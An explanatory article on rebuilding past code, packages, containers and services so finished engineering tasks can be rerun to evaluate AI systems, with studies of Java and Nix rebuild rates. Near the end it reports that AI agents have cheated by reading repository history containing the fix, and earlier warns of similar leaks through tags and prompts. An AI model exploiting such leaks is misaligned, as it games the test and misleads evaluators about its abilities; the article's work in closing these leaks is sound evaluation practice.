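# Restoring past codebases, tools and services so that old engineering tasks can be run again

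## What must be restored before an old task can be run again

One way to test whether an AI system can do engineering or research work is to give it work that people have already finished. An evaluator picks a past work item, such as a bug fix, a new feature or the diagnosis of a failed experiment, and restores the code, tools, data and services to their state before the work began. The evaluator then gives the AI system the original request and checks the result. The restored code, tools, data and services are called the restored environment, and its fidelity is how closely it behaves like the original for the purposes of the task.

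Finished work has some advantages over exercises that an evaluator makes up. The evaluator already has a solution. The work was also worth somebody's time. Bercovich (2026) recalls in *Good Benchmarks* that most of the first tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI systems on command-line work, came from something a contributor had once had to do at work. Any number of models can also start from the same position, which isn't possible with live work because the bug is gone once the first engineer fixes it. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) describes a test that Meta builds from its own developers' requests and compares it with the alternatives. Trying out two AI systems on live users takes weeks to give a statistically significant answer. Running a new system silently beside the old one doesn't disturb anyone, but the results change from run to run.

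### How a pull request records the work

Programmers keep code in a repository, and a version-control program stores its history as a series of commits. Each commit records the content of every tracked file at one moment, so anyone can later restore those files exactly. Some companies keep most of their code in one very large repository, called a monorepo.

A pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into the shared code. Meta's engineers call it a diff. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that a PR on the hosting site holds the description, the reviewers' comments, the commits, the results of automated checks and a line-by-line view of the changes. An evaluator can take most of a task from a PR. The description or a linked bug report is the request, the commit just before the merge is the starting code, the merged change is the reference solution, and the tests that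 came with it are used for grading.

SWE-bench, the best-known public benchmark of this kind, applies that method to 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects, and OpenAI has also built tests from its own staff's pull requests. SWE-bench grades with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the correct change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that change, and they catch fixes that break something else.

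The parts of a PR do not always fit together as a task. People wrote them for colleagues who could ask questions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, and a description may leave out something that the tests require. Even a perfect copy of the old environment would not fix this, because the gap is in the record of the work.

### What surrounds the code

Returning to an old commit restores only the tracked files. The code also needs its dependencies, the packages by other authors that it calls, and those packages have dependencies of their own. Evaluators usually put all this into a container image, a packaged file system that runs on the host machine's kernel, whereas a virtual machine includes a full copy of an operating system, according to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*.

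The images for SWE-bench are built in three stages, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. The first stage installs Ubuntu Linux and a package manager. The second installs a Python version and packages that many tasks share, so 12 of these images serve all 850 tasks from the web framework Django. The third copies the repository and resets it to the commit that the task needs. The package list for one Django task asks for version 3.3.2 "or later" of a library, so running the same script in different years can install different software. Epoch AI was able to build 2,290 of the 2,294 images. OpenAI, however, ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset, when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes the gap to infrastructure problems.

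The AI system reaches the environment through a harness, the program that gives the model its tools, runs it on the task and records what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which supplies tasks and grades them. Running an old task again can require restoring some of the agent harness's tools to their earlier state. Meta's code search and file navigation, for example, run as remote services that continuously index the newest code, and Jha and colleagues report that nobody can roll them back to match an old revision.

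### An invented example: the data loader that stalled a training job

In this invented case, a company is training a model on 256 graphics processors (GPUs) in 32 machines. Each GPU has its own process, called a rank. After every step the ranks combine their results in a collective operation, and none can continue until all have joined. One night the job stops making progress. Half an hour later, rank 17 reports a timeout in the collective operation and the job fails.

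The engineer on duty suspects the network near rank 17 but finds nothing wrong with it. She restarts the job from its last checkpoint, waits for it to hang again, and collects the call stack of every process, which lists the functions the process is currently running. Of the 256 ranks, 255 are waiting in the collective operation. Rank 203 is stuck in the data loader, the code that fetches training examples, waiting for a batch.

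The loader reads from remote storage in a background thread. The engineer learns from a chat thread that another team released a new version of the company's storage library two weeks earlier, and that a slow read now raises a different kind of error. The loader does not catch that error, so the background thread dies and the main process waits forever on an empty queue. Her twelve-line fix catches the new error and retries the read. She also adds a test that runs on a laptop, in which a fake storage client raises the error once and the loader has to deliver the batch within five seconds.

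| Layer of the environment | What the engineer used | What her test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source and untracked files | The repository before the fix, and a launch configuration on her own disk that she never committed | The repository |
| Compilers and tools | Python, a compiler for the loader's C++ code, a program that dumps call stacks | Python and the compiler |
| Third-party packages | PyTorch and the communication library beneath it | PyTorch |
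| Internal libraries | The storage library, in the version with the new error | The same version |
| Data | The training files and the last checkpoint | Nothing |
| Remote services | Storage, code search, the automated build service | Nothing |
| Accelerators and job scheduler | 256 GPUs, and the scheduler that restarted the job | Nothing |
| Logs and discussions | 256 logs, the call stacks, the chat thread | Nothing |

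Real incidents are similar. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on a diagnosis system at ByteDance, describes a large training job that went idle. Engineers collected call stacks from the suspect machines and grouped the identical ones. One rank was stuck in the data loader while its neighbours waited for it in a broadcast, a collective operation in which one rank sends data to the others. The false lead at rank 17 is also realistic. *SCOUT* (2026) cites an analysis of PyTorch jobs in which almost all timeouts came from ranks that were out of sync with one another, so the rank that reports a timeout may be healthy.

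The closest parallel comes from *EROICA* (2025), which describes a troubleshooting system for clusters with about 100,000 GPUs in total. A robotics training job on 128 GPUs hung while preloading data. Traces from all workers showed one blocked in a queue and the rest idle. The customer gave the name of the stuck function and the relevant code to Cursor, an AI coding tool, which immediately found that a debugging line had triggered a collective operation the other ranks never joined. Cursor also wrote the fix, but the traces had already narrowed the search from a whole cluster to one function. An evaluator who turned this incident into a task would have to decide whether the AI system starts from that function or from the hung job. Starting from the hung job requires the old traces or a cluster on which to make new ones. Old traces may be hard to find. In another *EROICA* case, a job on 3,072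 GPUs, the published plot for one function covers only 16 workers because the cluster had destroyed the data of the other 3,056.

### The minimum check: the reference solution passes and the empty patch fails

Before using a restored task, an evaluator should check that all its tests pass with the reference solution in place and that the fail-to-pass tests fail with an empty patch, a submission that changes nothing. Both results must hold every time the tests are run.

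Running the reference solution and running an empty patch catch different faults. If the reference solution fails, something it needs is missing or has changed. *BackportBench* (2025), a benchmark about carrying fixes over to older versions of software, excludes any task in which every test fails both with and without the fix, because the likely cause is a broken setup. If the empty patch passes, the tests don't detect the missing work, and every AI system gets credit without doing it. At Meta, Jha and colleagues found that sandbox errors, timeouts and memory crashes had made unrelated tests fail on the old code. Those tests entered the benchmark as fail-to-pass tests, and later they passed with an empty patch and inflated the scores.

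*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from working code, removes the effect of an old change and then puts it back. The target tests must pass at the start, fail after the removal and pass again after the restoration. *FeatureBench* (2026) removes a feature from a project and applies the same kind of check with the feature removed and with it restored.

How many repetitions are enough depends on how unreliable the tests are. If a test gives a wrong result with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then *n* runs miss the fault with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a test that goes wrong one time in twenty, three runs miss the fault 86% of the time and a hundred runs miss it 0.6% of the time. This supports Bercovich's requirement of hundreds of repeated runs without a failure. Meta runs each test only three times on the old code, treats the first two runs as warm-up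 and counts only the third, then filters out failures that match known infrastructure errors. It does not rerun the reference solution at this point, because it only considers tests that last passed on the current code. An earlier filter for tests with no link to the change partly makes up for the small number of runs. Leftover files or exhausted memory can make many runs fail together, so each run should start from a clean copy to help keep the runs independent.

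The evaluator should also check why the empty patch fails. *SWE-Factory* (2025) gives an example in which the test file imported a function that did not exist yet, so the test program crashed before running any tests. With the reference solution, all 21 tests passed. This formally counts as a change from fail to pass, but an AI system that solved the problem and named its function differently would crash the tests in the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task with this defect, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions.

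### Why a valid task can still sit in an unfaithful environment

The right-hand column of the table shows how little the check covers. The data-loader task would still pass on both sides every time if an evaluator left out the GPUs, the storage service, the training data, the logs and the chat thread. Applying the twelve-line patch or the empty one requires no investigation, but the engineer spent her night investigating, and an AI system would have to investigate too.

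Whether the gap makes the task harder or easier depends on the request. If the AI system is told only that the job hangs, it must find the fault by reading code, without call stacks, which is harder than what the engineer did. If the evaluator instead uses the engineer's PR description, which she wrote after finding the cause ("loader hangs when the storage client raises the new timeout error"), the system already has the diagnosis and only needs to make a small edit. Meta avoids this second distortion by using the developer's original prompt word for word.

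Some evidence suggests that tools outside the tests affect results. On Meta's tasks, Jha and colleagues compared a basic harness with one that had about three times as many tools, including code navigation and a search of internal knowledge, and the richer harness solved more. Its prompts also differed, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement. In a narrower comparison, adding files of developers' notes on conventions and build details raised the basic harness's solve rate by 6.4 percentage points but did not improve the richer one's, which already had much of the same help. Hardware limits also affect results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and loosest limits, with the same model, harness and tasks. Under tight limits, some models ran out of memory while installing packages,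 before they had written any of the solution.

An environment can also contain information that gives away the solution. Epoch AI warns that after a reset to an old commit, version tags or stray commits may still provide access to later code, including the fix. At Meta, a prompt such as "address the CI failure on diff D123" (CI is the automated build and test service) could lead the AI system to look up the finished diff, so the team removes prompts that name the diff. The two-sided check can't detect such leaks.

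For tasks that involve diagnosis, Bercovich sets a stricter standard for the reference solution: it should inspect the system, find out what is wrong and only then repair it, using only what the AI system has. A merged PR almost never meets that standard, because it contains only the repair. For the data loader, somebody would have to write down the rest of the night's work as steps that a person or a script can repeat, from the timeout at rank 17 to the stack of rank 203 and then to the change in the storage library. Those steps would fail in the restored environment wherever a layer they need is missing.

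## Engineering analysis: which parts can be frozen exactly

Much of what surrounds an engineer's code is files, which can be copied exactly. Hardware, services on other machines and running programs are harder to save, and some are impossible to save.

How exact the copy needs to be depends on its use. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes several levels. A bitwise reproduction has the same bytes as the original. A functional reproduction has the same software at the same versions, though some bytes may differ. The loosest level, rebuildability, only requires the build to finish. Functional reproduction is usually enough for an old engineering task because it prevents changes in library versions, which can easily affect a bug fix, and allows differences that rarely do, such as a new timestamp in an installation log.

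### Source code, submodules and large files

Git, the most widely used version-control program, identifies everything it stores by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the content. Changing one character changes the hash. A commit contains the hash of a directory listing, which contains the hashes of the files and subdirectories below it, so the commit's hash fixes every tracked file. According to Git's manual, these objects never change, and anyone with the hash can recover the exact content as long as the object still exists.

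A commit may no longer exist if it was never merged. Git can delete commits that no branch, tag or local log leads to. When a programmer amends a commit, only an entry in the log on their own machine preserves the old version, and that entry expires. The merged state of a PR is therefore safe, but the code as it stood halfway through a review may be gone. An evaluator might want that code to test whether an AI system can act on a reviewer's comment.

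Submodules and large files need extra care because the main repository contains only references to them. A submodule is a separate repository that appears as a directory inside another one. According to Git's page on submodules, the parent repository stores the hash of the required commit and a URL for obtaining it. Git Large File Storage (LFS) replaces a big file, such as a dataset, with a small pointer containing the file's hash and size, and stores the file itself on another server, as GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* describes. A hash can verify a file but can't recreate it, so if the submodule's repository has closed or the LFS server has been cleared, the restored commit will be incomplete. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping copies of the submodules and large files with the main repository.

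### Lockfiles, hashes and deleted packages

A project usually lists the packages it needs by name, often with a minimum version. An installer such as pip, the standard one for Python, then chooses versions that fit. pip's *Repeatable Installs* describes increasingly strict ways to repeat an installation. Programmers can pin each package to one version, and the command `pip freeze` writes such a list for everything installed, including the dependencies of dependencies. They can add a hash for each file, so that pip rejects a file with different content. They can also build all the packages once and store them in one archive, called a wheelhouse, which can be installed without a package server. The compiled packages in it usually work only on one operating system and type of processor.

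A lockfile records exact package versions and usually their hashes. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* defines a standard format for Python lockfiles, but it is recent. pip 26.1 added installation from these files only as an experimental feature, according to PyPA's *Announcement* of that version. Older Python projects have lockfiles in other formats or none. According to pip's manual, the lockfiles pip generates are guaranteed only for the Python version and platform on which they were generated.

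The installer is part of the environment too. Epoch AI's engineer lost a day to a pip setting while building the images for SWE-bench. He set `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1`, which makes a modern pip stop keeping downloaded files. Some images then failed to build because the oldest tasks use old versions of Python that come with old versions of pip, and versions before 19 crash on that setting. A Django task from 2015, for example, has pip 10. Epoch AI got all the images to work by setting the value to 0, which turns the cache off in both old and new versions.

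Pinning a package's version without a hash does not fully determine which file is installed. One release of a Python package can contain several files, such as the source code and ready-built packages for different Python versions. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, explains that maintainers could previously add files to a release at any time, so two installations of the same version could use different files. PyPI introduced the 14-day limit in July 2026 but asks users not to rely on it yet. Late additions were probably a small problem for evaluators, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

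Deleted packages cause more trouble, because no pin or hash can bring them back. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) lists several cases. In April 2023 the maintainers of `codecov` deleted the whole project. They later re-created it with one new release, but every installation pinned to an old release stayed broken. In June 2024 PySimpleGUI, with about 25,000 downloads a day, changed its licence and removed nearly all its earlier releases. Woodruff and Challande proposed that PyPI allow deletion only within 72 hours of upload, but withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because the Python enhancement process turned out to be the wrong place to set PyPI's policy. The main indexes for Rust and Java do not let users delete packages at all.

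Some deletions are harmless for this purpose. *Removing never-accessed files* (2026) describes how piwheels, which builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, is removing files from before 2026 that nobody has ever downloaded. Such files cannot have been part of a past environment, although an evaluator who rebuilds an old project on a different Python version might need one.

### How one unpinned dependency changes a build a year later

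The web framework Flask gives a real example. Flask depends on another library, Werkzeug, which many projects never mention in their own requirements.

1. In October 2022 a programmer fixes a bug in a web application. The requirements file pins Flask to version 2.2.2 and has no line for Werkzeug. Flask 2.2.2 accepts Werkzeug 2.2.2 or anything later. Since 2.2.2 is the newest version at the time, pip installs it. The tests pass and the team merges the fix.
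2. In October 2023 an evaluator checks out the commit from just before the fix. The requirements file is the same to the byte.
3. The evaluator runs pip, which installs Flask 2.2.2 as before. The newest Werkzeug is now 3.0. It satisfies "2.2.2 or later", so pip installs that.
4. Werkzeug 3.0 no longer contains a function called `url_quote`, which Flask 2.2.2 imports when it starts. The application crashes before running any of its own code, and every test fails with or without the fix.

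The minimum check catches this fault because the reference solution fails. It would also catch a new Werkzeug version that fixed the original bug, because the empty patch would pass. It would miss a version that changed only a warning or the behavior of an unrelated page, even though an AI system might spend time on either.

The set of packages can change along with their versions. Astral's documentation for its installer uv gives the example of the single line `flask>=2.0.0`. This line resolves to six packages with the lowest allowed versions and seven with the newest versions at the time of writing, because newer releases of Flask also need a library called blinker.

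### Asking for packages as of a past date

If nobody kept a lockfile, an evaluator can tell the installer to ignore package versions uploaded after a certain date. In the Flask example, a cutoff in October 2022 makes pip select Werkzeug 2.2.2 again. The option is called `--exclude-newer` in uv and `--uploaded-prior-to` in pip. The pip maintainer ichard26 (2026) recommends the pip option in *whats new in pip 26.0* for projects that are years old and have no lockfile. A cutoff of 1 January includes packages uploaded that day in uv but excludes them in pip.

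The cutoff date can come from the commit history. In *uv pip install --exclude-newer example*, Willison points to the tests of the `typing_extensions` package, which read the date of the latest commit and pass it to uv. This is convenient for an evaluator with hundreds of old commits, but it only produces a likely environment. uv installs the newest package versions available on that date, while the programmer may still have been using versions installed three months earlier.

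Date queries also depend on upload times, which some package servers don't provide. uv compares the cutoff with each file's upload time and, according to Astral's documentation, treats a file without one as unavailable by default. PyPI provides upload times for all files, but companies often reach it through their own servers. Choy (2026), in *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip*, warns that the date options may fail behind Artifactory, a common product for running such servers. uv's cutoff also doesn't affect dependencies that come straight from a Git repository.

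Operating system packages need their own archive. Debian, a Linux distribution, runs snapshot.debian.org, which has copies of its main package archive going back to 2005. In the site's example from 2009, the copies are roughly six hours apart. To use one, an evaluator adds a line with the desired date to the package manager's list of sources and turns off a check that would reject the old index as expired. If no copy exists for that exact time, the site provides the latest one before it. The archive held 172 terabytes in October 2024, but it has gaps. The snapshots from 4 to 8 September 2019 are lost because somebody uploaded a package whose file name was too long for the site's database.

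### Nix, Guix and Bazel

Nix and Guix are package managers that pin both the version of each package and how it is built. Every package has a description that lists all the inputs of its build, including the source archive with its hash, the compiler, the libraries and the build script. Nix calculates a hash from this description and puts it in the name of the directory where it stores the result. A change to any input, including an indirect dependency, leads to a new directory, so old and new versions can coexist on one machine. Nix normally builds the package in isolation and without general network access, so the build cannot use anything that the description leaves out.

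Guix keeps its package descriptions in a Git repository. An evaluator with the right commit can therefore use `guix time-machine` to request every package as it stood then, down to the basic C library. The old source archives, or a stored copy of the build results, must still exist. Identical inputs also do not always produce identical bytes, because some compilers write the time or a random value into their output. Some old packages no longer build because their tests use a security certificate that has since expired.

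Malka and colleagues recommend tools such as Nix to people who need exact rebuilding, and note that these tools can also produce container images. But an evaluator needs the company to have used them when the work was done. To describe an old project in Nix afterwards, someone must find out which versions it had, which is the original problem.

Bazel, a build tool that Google created for its monorepo, applies a similar principle to the steps inside a build. A build is hermetic if its result depends only on declared inputs. For each step, such as compiling one file, programmers declare what it reads, and Bazel can run the step in a sandbox that hides the project's other files. Bazel can also check archives downloaded from the internet against hashes that programmers provide.

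Many Bazel builds are only partly hermetic. Unless a team has declared a compiler as an input, Bazel uses whichever C++ compiler it finds on the machine, so the same commit can produce different programs on an old machine and a new one. In the invented case of the stalled training job, part of the loader is written in C++. If the compiler was not declared, that part could fail to build a year later even with every source file in place.

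### Internal libraries

Public archives do not help with libraries that only one company uses. The most reliable way to keep them is vendoring, which means copying a library's source into the repository of the project that uses it. The old commit then contains the old library. A monorepo has much the same effect, because one commit covers both the project and the internal libraries. According to pip's documentation, a list of hashes can replace a vendored copy as a check on the content, but it does not keep the content available.

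Many companies instead publish internal libraries as numbered releases on a package server. For the stalled job, the evaluator needs the version of the storage library that raises the new error. If the server's cleanup rules have removed that release, someone has to rebuild it from the storage team's repository, with the compiler and packages that team had at the time.

Even an exact copy of an internal library may not work. A storage library from last year sends requests in last year's format, and the storage service may have stopped accepting them. The engineer's test avoids this problem because it uses a fake client, but if an AI system tried to run the real loader, its requests might be rejected.

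### Why an image is a copy and a Dockerfile is a recipe

Docker, the best-known container program, creates an image from a text file called a Dockerfile, which lists commands such as starting from a base image, installing packages and copying the project's files. The image is the file system these commands produce. It consists of layers, each with its own hash. The image as a whole also has a hash, called its digest. Anyone who downloads an image by its digest gets the same bytes that the original build produced.

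A Dockerfile does not guarantee the same image each time it is built, because it records the commands but not the files that went into the image (*Idiomatic and Reproducible Software Builds using Containers for Reliable Computing*, 2017). Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, gives a three-line example that starts from `python:3.11-slim` and installs the libraries Flask and requests. The result depends on which base image currently has that name and which versions of the two libraries are the newest. An improved version names the base image by its hash, pins Flask to 3.0.0 and sets a fixed timestamp for the build. Two builds of it were identical.

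Solarin built each Dockerfile twice on one platform, which mainly reveals differences that appear even when little time passes between builds. The improved example could still build differently a year later, because it pins Flask but not Werkzeug. Many of the differences Solarin found do not matter for an old engineering task. For instance, installation logs and Python's compiled files contain the time of installation. When Solarin rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers differed in size from the published ones, by nine bytes and two bytes, but the layer with the Go tools was identical.

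The differences become more serious over longer periods. Malka and colleagues reran Docker builds from 2023 less than two years later, and 72% still worked. Of the 1,096 new images they could compare with the originals, only 70 had exactly the same package versions.

A stored image preserves an environment as it was when the image was built. Epoch AI's images for SWE-bench let everyone use the same environment from now on, but Epoch AI built them years after programmers had fixed many of the bugs, some of which date from 2015. Where the build scripts didn't specify a software version, the images contain one chosen at build time. Epoch AI also tagged all its images `latest`, and a tag's owner can move it to a different image. An evaluator who wants to repeat a test later should therefore record the image's digest.

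### What a container leaves out

A container uses the host's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, disks and devices, so an old image on a new host runs old programs on a new kernel. This doesn't affect most programs, but tasks that involve memory limits, file-system behaviour or performance measurements are more likely to give different results.

The part of a GPU driver inside the kernel belongs to the host, and the container usually gets the matching libraries from the host when it starts. The image may also contain a version of PyTorch that is older than the host's GPUs and has no code that runs on them. CPUs raise a similar problem, because each image is built for one type. Epoch AI built nearly all the SWE-bench images for the common x86-64 type but only 1,819 for ARM, and it has not tested the ARM images.

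The clock also comes from the host. A test that creates a subscription ending on 31 December 2025 and expects it to be active will fail in 2026, even if every file is unchanged. Some tools can give a program a false time, but secure connections to real servers may then fail because the servers' certificates are not yet valid at the false time.

Images normally don't contain passwords or access tokens, since anyone with the image could read them. The server that issued a token will reject even an exact copy once the token expires. The evaluator has to create new credentials, preferably ones that give access only to test systems.

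Everything reached over the network also stays outside. For the stalled job, this includes the storage service, the automated build service and code search. It also includes training data if the container reads it from a remote disk. In principle, though, data is easy to freeze, as somebody has to keep a copy with a hash and pay for the space.

### What a snapshot with memory adds

A container image stores files but not running programs, so when an evaluator starts a container, every program in it runs from the beginning. The image is enough to reproduce a bug that appears whenever the tests run, but it does not contain a fault that took six hours of training to appear.

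A virtual machine can preserve such a fault. It has its own kernel and runs under a program called a hypervisor, which imitates the hardware. The hypervisor can pause the machine and save its memory, processor registers, virtual device state and disk. After a restore, the machine continues from the next instruction with the same processes and half-finished work. If someone had saved the machine with rank 203 during the hang, any number of AI systems could start from that state, attach a debugger to the stuck data loader and see that the background thread had died and the queue was empty.

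A snapshot of one machine does not restore the job, because the loader's connections to the storage service and to the other ranks will have closed. To bring back the whole hang, the company would have to save all 32 machines at practically the same moment and account for messages travelling between them. With one terabyte of memory in each machine, that could take up to 32 terabytes for one incident. The hypervisor often can't save the memory of a physical GPU that the virtual machine controls directly, and it needs a compatible processor for the restore. The restored machine's clock may also start at the old time and then jump forward, which can trigger timeouts that were not part of the original fault.

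Somebody also has to take the snapshot while the fault is happening. An engineer whose expensive job has stalled normally wants to restart it, and restarting destroys the state an evaluator would want later.

### How much space the images take

SWE-bench builds its one image per task in three stages, which reduces storage by letting tasks share layers. According to its *Docker Setup Guide*, there is a single base image, then about 60 environment images, then the images for individual tasks. The guide estimates that storing the base and environment images takes about 100 GB, and storing all the images takes about 2,000 GB.

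Epoch AI could not work out where the 2,000 GB figure came from. Adding up the images separately gives 3,129 GiB, but this counts a shared layer once for every image that uses it. Counting each layer only once gives 684 GiB.

Epoch AI then reduced this to 67 GiB, mostly by moving files from the thousands of task layers to the environment layers. The top layer of one typical Django task took up 330 MB, including 291 MB of repository history that was nearly the same for every Django task. Moving the repository download down one layer shrank the top layer to 40 MB. For the plotting library matplotlib, scripts installed a large set of typesetting and video programs separately for every task. Installing them in the shared layer cut the top layer of one matplotlib task from 1,900 MB to 110 MB.

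*How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) describes how LogicStar, a company that develops coding agents, shrank the Docker images for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a method called delta layering. LogicStar sorted each project's tasks by date and built each image on top of the previous one, so that each new layer contains only what changed. Docker allows at most 125 layers in an image, so Django needed two chains of images. The method failed at first because Git packs its history into one large file and rewrites that file when the history grows, so LogicStar split the history into one small pack per task. It also deleted leftovers from the build, including an installer that took up 136 MB in every image, and compressed all the layers together.

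| Set of images | Original size | Epoch AI | LogicStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2,290 images | 684 GiB | 67 GiB | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 images, uncompressed | 189 GiB (Epoch AI) or 240 GiB (LogicStar) | 30 GiB | 31 GiB |
| SWE-bench Verified, compressed for download | 106 GiB | – | 12.4 GiB, or 5 GiB as a single archive |

The fiftyfold reduction in LogicStar's title compares the uncompressed original images with the compressed new ones. When both are uncompressed, the reduction is about eightfold, not far from Epoch AI's sixfold. The single archive needs little storage, averaging about 10 MiB per task.

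Sharing one download of a repository's newest version between tasks would save space more simply, but its later history can reveal the fix. LogicStar reports that AI agents have used such history to cheat, and includes only the history up to the time of each task. Epoch AI wanted its images to be identical to those from the original scripts, so it kept the same history.

### What nobody can freeze and what nobody saved

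An evaluator cannot save a GPU cluster, another company's website or the passage of time in a file, and instead has to find similar hardware, use a stand-in service or set a false clock. The company's own services are a less clear case. The storage team could in principle save its service's code, settings and data at one moment, but for a large system in constant use, this might not be worth doing just to rerun old tasks.

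Most other losses could have been avoided. Malka and colleagues found the addresses of 3,620 images in build logs from 2023. Each image was an exact copy of an environment that had worked, but 2,079 were no longer accessible. The launch configuration that the engineer never committed is a few lines of text, and the call stacks she collected would fit on any laptop, so both could have been saved.

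A company can start keeping lockfiles, image digests, uncommitted files and logs now for future work. For finished work, the evaluator has to use whatever survives and fill the gaps with methods such as date queries. In the table, "yes" means an exact copy is possible if somebody saves the item in time.

| Layer | Method | Exact copy possible? | Usual cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked source code | Git commit | Yes | Git has deleted commits that were never merged |
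| Submodules and large files | Hash in the repository, with a separate copy of the content | Yes | The other server no longer has the content |
| Uncommitted files, logs, call stacks | Copy made at the time | Yes | Nobody saved them |
| Third-party packages | Lockfile with hashes, with stored package files | Yes | No lockfile, or a deleted release |
| Third-party packages without a lockfile | Package index as of a past date | No, only a likely reconstruction | Missing upload times, or the original machine had older packages |
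| Operating-system packages | Dated archive such as snapshot.debian.org | Yes | The build script installs the newest versions |
| Compilers and build tools | Nix, Guix, or Bazel with a declared compiler | Yes | The build used whatever compiler was on the machine |
| Internal libraries | Vendored source or a monorepo commit | Yes | The package server has deleted old releases |
| Complete file system | Container image, identified by its digest | Yes | Somebody kept only the Dockerfile |
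| Data and checkpoints | Stored copy with a hash | Yes | Deletion to save space |
| Kernel and running programs | Virtual-machine snapshot with memory | Yes, for one machine without physical GPUs | Nobody took it while the fault was present |
| GPUs and other hardware | The same model, with the old driver | No | The company has replaced the hardware |
| Clock | False time for the program | No | Certificates and fixed dates in tests |
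| Credentials | New credentials for test systems | The text yes, its validity no | Expiry |
| Services run by other companies | Stand-in service | No | The service has changed or closed |

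## Experiments on public repositories: rebuilding old snapshots

Few projects have saved their old environments completely, so researchers have measured how much an outsider can still rebuild from public sources. The simplest method is to check out each old commit, run the project's build tool and count the builds that succeed.

Tufano, Palomba and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, used a program to try to compile 219,395 commits from 100 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. All the projects used Maven, a build tool that reads a configuration file, downloads the packages it lists and compiles the code. The researchers copied the repositories in September 2014, then ran the program for eleven weeks on three servers. It ran no tests, so a commit only had to compile to count as a success.

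On average, 38% of a project's commits compiled, and the median was about 30%. According to the error messages, 58% of the errors occurred while Maven was looking for or downloading a dependency. Parsing errors, such as those caused by a malformed configuration file, made up 10%, and errors in compiling the source code only 4%. The other 28% did not fit any of these groups.

One missing package can stop months of commits from compiling. In Oozie, 408 consecutive commits from September 2011 to July 2012 failed because Maven could not find one version of a logging library. The failures stopped when a developer updated most of the project's dependencies. In contrast, all 1,759 commits of Qpid Proton compiled. That project depended on only two libraries, and its developers always chose major releases.

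Older commits compiled less often, although the size of the difference depends on which average is used. In the median project, 12% of the commits from the earliest quarter of the history compiled, against 47% from the latest quarter. The means are much closer, at 36% and 44%. Many projects compiled either almost completely or hardly at all, so a change in only a few projects can move the median a long way.

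Tufano and colleagues could not tell whether a failing commit had ever compiled. In the Oltu project, 193 commits failed because Maven could not download a library for secure logins. The developers may have entered a wrong reference, in which case the code never compiled, or the reference may have been correct until someone removed the library. Only the second is a restoration problem. A commit that never compiled would rarely be the starting point of a real work item.

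### The same commits six years later

In *Revisiting the building of past snapshots* (2022), Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and colleagues report repeating the experiment in 2020, which makes it possible to see how age affects commits that once compiled. Six of the 100 repositories had disappeared, and 19 others lacked some or all of the commits. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, had entries for all 25, but only four of the downloads were complete, so the new experiment covers 79 projects.

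| 101,811 commits with a Maven configuration, from 79 projects | 2014 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that compiled | 22,737 | 14,664 |
| Share of all these commits | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Mean share per project | 37.2% | 25.1% |
| Median share per project | 28.6% | 8.7% |

The share of all commits is lower than the mean per project because projects with long histories compiled less often and contribute more commits.

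Of the 22,737 commits that compiled in 2014, 8,257 (36%) failed in 2020, a loss of about 8% a year if it was steady. Only 184 commits went from failing to compiling. Maven could not obtain a dependency in 59% of the new failures, and the compiler did not reject the source code in any of them. Official releases were usually still available, but direct links to files and interim versions of packages were much less reliable.

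For an evaluator, the 36% loss is more informative than the overall success rates, because a merged PR normally starts from code that built at the time. It is still a rough guide, because some of the commits were already years old in 2014 and the most fragile ones had probably failed before the first count. The second team also wrote its own program and ran every build in a container with Java 8, which may have caused some of the new failures.

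Maes-Bermejo and colleagues then tried 80 other Java projects, all popular, at least five years old and still active. Of the commits with a build configuration, 35% compiled. This sample included two more build tools, Ant and Gradle, and some builds failed because of how the researchers' script called them. The script ran an Ant task named "compile", which 8,615 commits did not have. It also set Gradle to skip a task named "test", and 5,215 commits failed because they had no such task. These two problems caused nearly 8% of all failures, and a person could have fixed most of them with little effort. Another 1,083 builds stopped because Git LFS, the Git extension for large files, was not installed.

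The rates from both Java studies are therefore closer to a minimum, showing what one fixed script can do without help. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues suggest looking for the right build command in the configuration of the project's automated build service, which is usually versioned in the same repository as the code. If a library version is missing, they suggest using the version from the next commit that builds. This makes the restoration less faithful, because the code then runs with a library version its programmer did not have.

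### Why old Nix packages almost always rebuild

Experiments with Nix, a package manager that pins every input of a build, have had nearly the opposite result. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2024) used Nixpkgs, the main collection of Nix package descriptions. They first recalculated the build environments for about 7 million packages in 200 revisions from 2017 to 2023, and 99.99% were identical to the originals. They then rebuilt the packages of the 2017 revision, and 14,452 of the 14,461 that had built at the time (99.94%) built again. Three of the nine failures came from build scripts that rejected the kernel version or the operating system.

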